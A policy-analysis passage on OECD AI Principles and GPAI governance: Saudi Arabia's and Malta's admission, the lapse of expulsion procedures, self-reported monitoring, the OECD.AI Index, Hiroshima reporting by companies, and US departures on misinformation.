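The ministers in Belgrade agreed that the Slovak Republic would host their next meeting in Bratislava at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, which lists the texts GPAI's Council has adopted, includes none from after the Belgrade meeting.

The Council probably did not meet in Bratislava, though it may have met there without adopting a declaration. Under the merger plan, members could change how often the Council met, and the host country was expected to pay. Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside a larger summit on AI, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs. In its summary of that meeting, GPAI (2026) said the Belgrade Declaration had guided its recent work and did not mention Bratislava.

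The New Delhi meeting produced a summary rather than a new declaration, so the Belgrade declaration is still the latest on the OECD's list. It dates from before the ministers welcomed two countries in New Delhi.

### Malta and Saudi Arabia

Malta and Saudi Arabia were the first countries to join GPAI after the merger. Malta was already an Adherent in December 2023. In the Maltese Ministry for the Economy's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), the minister, Silvio Schembri, described membership as a way to help shape AI's future and access international expertise, and he expected it to help Maltese start-ups.

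Saudi Arabia moved faster, joining GPAI about eight months after adhering to the Recommendation. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported the announcement on 21 February. Because Saudi Arabia adhered in 2025, it has formally accepted the 2024 clauses on misinformation and on overriding AI systems. India, a founder of GPAI, apparently has not formally accepted them.

GPAI's ministers argued in New Delhi that a wider membership brings more national and regional perspectives to a shared approach. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reports a similar argument from Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, who said that his country's membership would extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. Since AI products cross borders, the members of a partnership that left out whole regions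 would know less about how those products fail.

In 2024 ministers wanted a "particular focus on low and middle-income countries", but the new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both high-income countries. Senegal is still GPAI's only member from sub-Saharan Africa.

Saudi Arabia's admission is also hard to reconcile with GPAI's stated values. Ministers had listed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights among their "shared core values" in the Belgrade Declaration. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy without an elected parliament. It also had to meet the condition of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, and the Council's summary does not explain how members decided that it had. Governments can read an application under the admission procedure, but nobody is required to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the condition was met.

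Alghamdi pointed out that Saudi Arabia had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online database, and ranked third in the world for such contributions. The total is good evidence of activity but weak evidence of respect for human rights, because a policy that expanded state surveillance would count as much as one that restricted it.

Saudi Arabia had already adhered to the Recommendation in June 2025. Joining GPAI added a vote on the partnership's work and the power to block future applicants, including any with better human rights records. A defender of the decision could argue that Saudi Arabia has now made a public commitment on human rights and AI that other governments can quote back to it, and that keeping it out would not have protected anyone there. This is a reasonable argument for letting the country adhere to the Recommendation, but a weaker one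 for giving it these powers.

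## What the commitment requires and how it is checked

A government that ignores the OECD AI Principles faces no penalty under the Recommendation, which creates no court or complaints procedure. Other governments can criticise it at meetings, and the OECD can mention the matter in a periodic report. Before the merger, GPAI's members could expel a country for acting against the Principles.

### Review and expulsion

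Under the Terms of Reference that GPAI adopted in 2022, membership created no legally binding obligations, but every member had to commit to the values in the Principles. A member that broke this commitment could lose its membership.

Either the Executive Council or the Steering Committee could open a review by simple majority. The Steering Committee had seats for six governments and six experts, so the experts needed the support of only one government to put a country under review.

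GPAI then had to inform the country in writing and invite it to respond. Ministers considered a written report and could end the country's membership by a two-thirds vote. With 29 members voting, a country and nine allies could have blocked its expulsion. An expelled country could apply again, explaining what it had done about the concerns. GPAI apparently never expelled a member.

The concept note that GPAI approved for the merger in 2024 has no equivalent clause. The new Steering Group cannot take decisions, and the Plenary, the partnership's main working body, decides by consensus. An accused country could therefore veto its own removal unless members agreed to exclude it from the decision.

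On its page about GPAI, the OECD requires countries seeking to join to "meet and sustain" the membership conditions, which implies that a country could later fail them. But the OECD doesn't specify there who would check or what would happen if a country failed. Read literally, the requirement also covers only new applicants, so it applies to Malta and Saudi Arabia but not to India or the United States.

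OECD procedure fills little of this gap. The OECD's founding convention lets a member withdraw on a year's notice but has no procedure for expelling one. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the OECD Council suspended Russia and Belarus, which are not OECD members, from taking part in OECD bodies. It is unclear whether the Council could do the same to a GPAI member. If it could, only GPAI's eight non-OECD members would be at risk, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise of equal footing.

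### What governments report about themselves

In practice, the main check on governments is monitoring. The 2019 Recommendation instructed the OECD's digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years, which led to the 2024 Report to Council. The report's main evidence came from an OECD database of national AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in each participating jurisdiction (national contact points) to enter new policies in a structured survey, with details such as the budget and the intended beneficiaries. In its December 2023 questionnaire, the OECD also asked delegates what difficulties they had met and whether the Principles were still relevant.

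In January 2024 the database contained 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas few countries had one in 2017. The OECD concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation, and took the large number of initiatives as a sign of their commitment.

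These figures count initiatives but don't measure their effects. A large research programme and a short set of guidelines can each count as one initiative. The officials who report the initiatives work for the governments under review, and the total may rise only because more officials are filling in the survey.

The figures also don't show what governments would have done without the Principles. If all the Adherents and the EU were among the 70 jurisdictions, they reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about seven for each of the others. But most Adherents are rich countries with well-staffed ministries, so they would probably have had more AI policies anyway.

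Some of the Report's examples cannot be effects of the Principles because they came first. Under transparency, the Report includes a French law on algorithms in government and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both from 2016, three years before the Recommendation. Another example, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, never became law because the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

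The Report includes some measures that constrain governments. Dutch public authorities, for instance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use algorithms. Such a requirement is better evidence of protection than a strategy document, but it doesn't show that the Principles caused it. To measure effects, governments would have to evaluate their own policies, and the Report found that mechanisms for doing so were still rare. Canada was an exception, with an observatory that tracks how its strategy is working.

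Most respondents to the questionnaire reported benefits from adhering to the Principles, such as guidance for national policy and closer alignment with other countries. Their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures, and some also lacked money or technical knowledge. Some asked the OECD to set up mechanisms to monitor and benchmark progress, which suggests they did not consider the existing survey sufficient. The respondents were officials who work on the subject with the OECD, so they had some reason to find the Principles useful.

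### The definition in binding law

The Recommendation's influence is clearest in the definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law adopted its November 2023 version. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. This evidence is stronger than a count of policies because anyone can compare the texts. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques in an annex, but the final Act closely follows the OECD's wording.

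The definition has legal force in the EU that it lacks in the Recommendation, because it helps determine which companies must comply with the Act and can be fined if they don't. The convention may spread the definition further. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, described the convention as the first legally binding AI treaty and counted 41 countries that had endorsed it, though it binds only those that ratify it.

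However, a definition determines only what a law covers. The EU decided for itself which uses of AI to ban and which to treat as high-risk. Most EU states had also already agreed to the definition as OECD members, which helps explain why the EU borrowed it. Through the OECD, they could settle the wording with the United States, Japan and others before putting it into law.

Elsewhere, the Principles have had a looser influence. The OECD reported that the UK's and Israel's AI principles reflect its own, and that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye based their national AI strategies on the Principles. Denmark and Ireland included them in public-sector guidelines. In the United States, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the OECD's method of classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations.

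### Scoring countries with the OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index, a more systematic check. The index scores OECD countries on five components, one for each of the Recommendation's five policies for governments.

According to the paper's foreword, the OECD (2026) built the Index from 28 AI-specific indicators. It put the figures on a common scale, estimated missing values, weighted each indicator and combined the results. Each step involves judgement. For example, a country that is strong in research but weak in training workers would score higher if the weights favoured research.

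The published results cover 2023 and 2024. They show large differences between countries and between components, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026). The OECD cautions that the Index is neither a ranking of countries nor "an absolute measure of implementation", and that year-to-year changes may reflect new indicators or data. The Index is therefore better for finding a country's relative weaknesses than for deciding whether it has kept its commitment.

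None of the Index's components corresponds to the five values-based principles, although the OECD describes it as anchored in all ten. A government could presumably score well by funding research and computing power while doing little about human rights or safety. The Index also doesn't yet cover countries outside the OECD, so it can't be used to assess how Egypt is carrying out the Recommendation or whether India, which apparently never adhered, is doing any worse.

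One aim of the OECD's *AI Index*, according to an earlier description of the project, was to inform the 2024 review of the Principles, but the Index came out almost two years too late. Its first results are also too early to show much about the 2024 revision, because one of the two years they cover ended before ministers adopted it.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD collects information from some AI actors through a separate scheme. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies then chaired by Japan, agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. At the G7's request, the OECD created a form on which organisations can describe how they carry out these actions. The OECD launched this reporting framework in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and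 publishes the reports online.

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and Fujitsu were among those that took part, according to an OECD press release reproduced in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which it had simplified to attract small and medium-sized firms. The new form combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one does it. It also caters for organisations that use advanced AI without developing it. The OECD (2026) invites organisations to update their reports every year.

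*Inside AI risk management* (2026), an OECD article giving the personal views of Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo, analyses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. A second OECD article, *Governing agentic AI* (2026) by Russo and Choi, covers AI agents, which 26 of the 31 organisations build or use. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

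That difference matters because how much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. The same model is much more dangerous when it can make payments from a company's bank account than when it can only draft emails. The other 18 organisations may assess their agents this way without reporting it.

Reporting is voluntary, so a careless company can choose not to report, and those that do report describe their own conduct. The companies that report are therefore probably more careful than the industry as a whole. Participation has also been modest. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported at the launch of version 2.0 that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the framework. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next review, but Rendtorff-Smith and her colleagues gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its forthcoming report.

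Publishing the reports puts some pressure on companies. Customers and journalists can compare a company's report with what it does, and competitors can ask why it left a question blank. But this pressure falls mainly on companies that have chosen to report.

### The United States and misinformation

The commitment leaves Adherents a lot of room, as US policy on misinformation shows. The United States has been an Adherent since 2019, helped to found GPAI, and is still on the OECD's list of GPAI members. In May 2024, it joined other governments in adding misinformation to principle 1.2. In July 2025, the White House recommended in America's AI Action Plan that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

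The recommendation does not clearly break the wording of the principle. Clause 1.2(a) is addressed to AI actors, and removing a subject from a voluntary guide doesn't stop any company from dealing with it. The White House presented the change as a protection for free speech, which the clause also requires AI actors to respect. The White House did not disregard false content altogether, since the plan also recommended helping courts detect fake evidence made with AI.

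The case against the United States rests on the opening of Section 1, in which Adherents agree to "promote and implement" the principles. A government could promote principle 1.2 without using NIST's framework, but it is hard to see how deleting the principle's subject matter from a leading federal guide promotes it. The deletion therefore conflicts with the purpose of the commitment, even if the wording could be read to allow it.

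In the same plan, the White House also named the OECD among several bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. This criticism does not amount to renouncing the Principles, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn its adherence.

None of the existing checks would settle the matter. The Index has no component for principle 1.2, and the Hiroshima framework covers companies. Under GPAI's old rules, a majority of governments could at least have opened a review and required ministers to consider a written report. They probably would not have done so, because they would not have wanted to lose the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

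### Whether non-binding principles matter

Luke Munn argued in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) that ethical principles for AI are often too vague to apply and have no consequences for those who ignore them. He was writing about AI ethics in general, but both criticisms fit the Recommendation fairly well. Adherents told the OECD that they struggled to turn the Principles into action, and the American case suggests that a government can depart from a principle with few consequences.

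The usual reply is that principles give governments common terms on which they can later build binding law. The history of the definition supports this, as does, to a lesser extent, the overlap between the Hiroshima framework and EU law. *Bridging frameworks* (Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, OECD, 2026) reports a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the framework's questions concern requirements that the EU's rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% (about 46% of the total) align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence for both.

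But the saving in work that Ségerie and Salter describe comes mainly from the law. A company that has already gathered evidence because the AI Act requires it can complete the voluntary report with little extra work. Their comparison gives good reason to think the two sets of rules are compatible, but it doesn't show that companies would gather the same evidence for a voluntary report where no law requires it.

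The two sides are partly arguing about different governments. The OECD's work was useful to the EU because the EU already wanted to regulate AI and needed a definition that its trading partners would recognise. The Principles are much less useful where a government doesn't want to act, because the only new reason they give it is the opinion of its peers. The most convincing evidence that the Principles influence policy would be a government that dropped a policy it wanted because it conflicted with them. A database of initiatives is unlikely to record such a case, since it lists only the policies that governments adopt.
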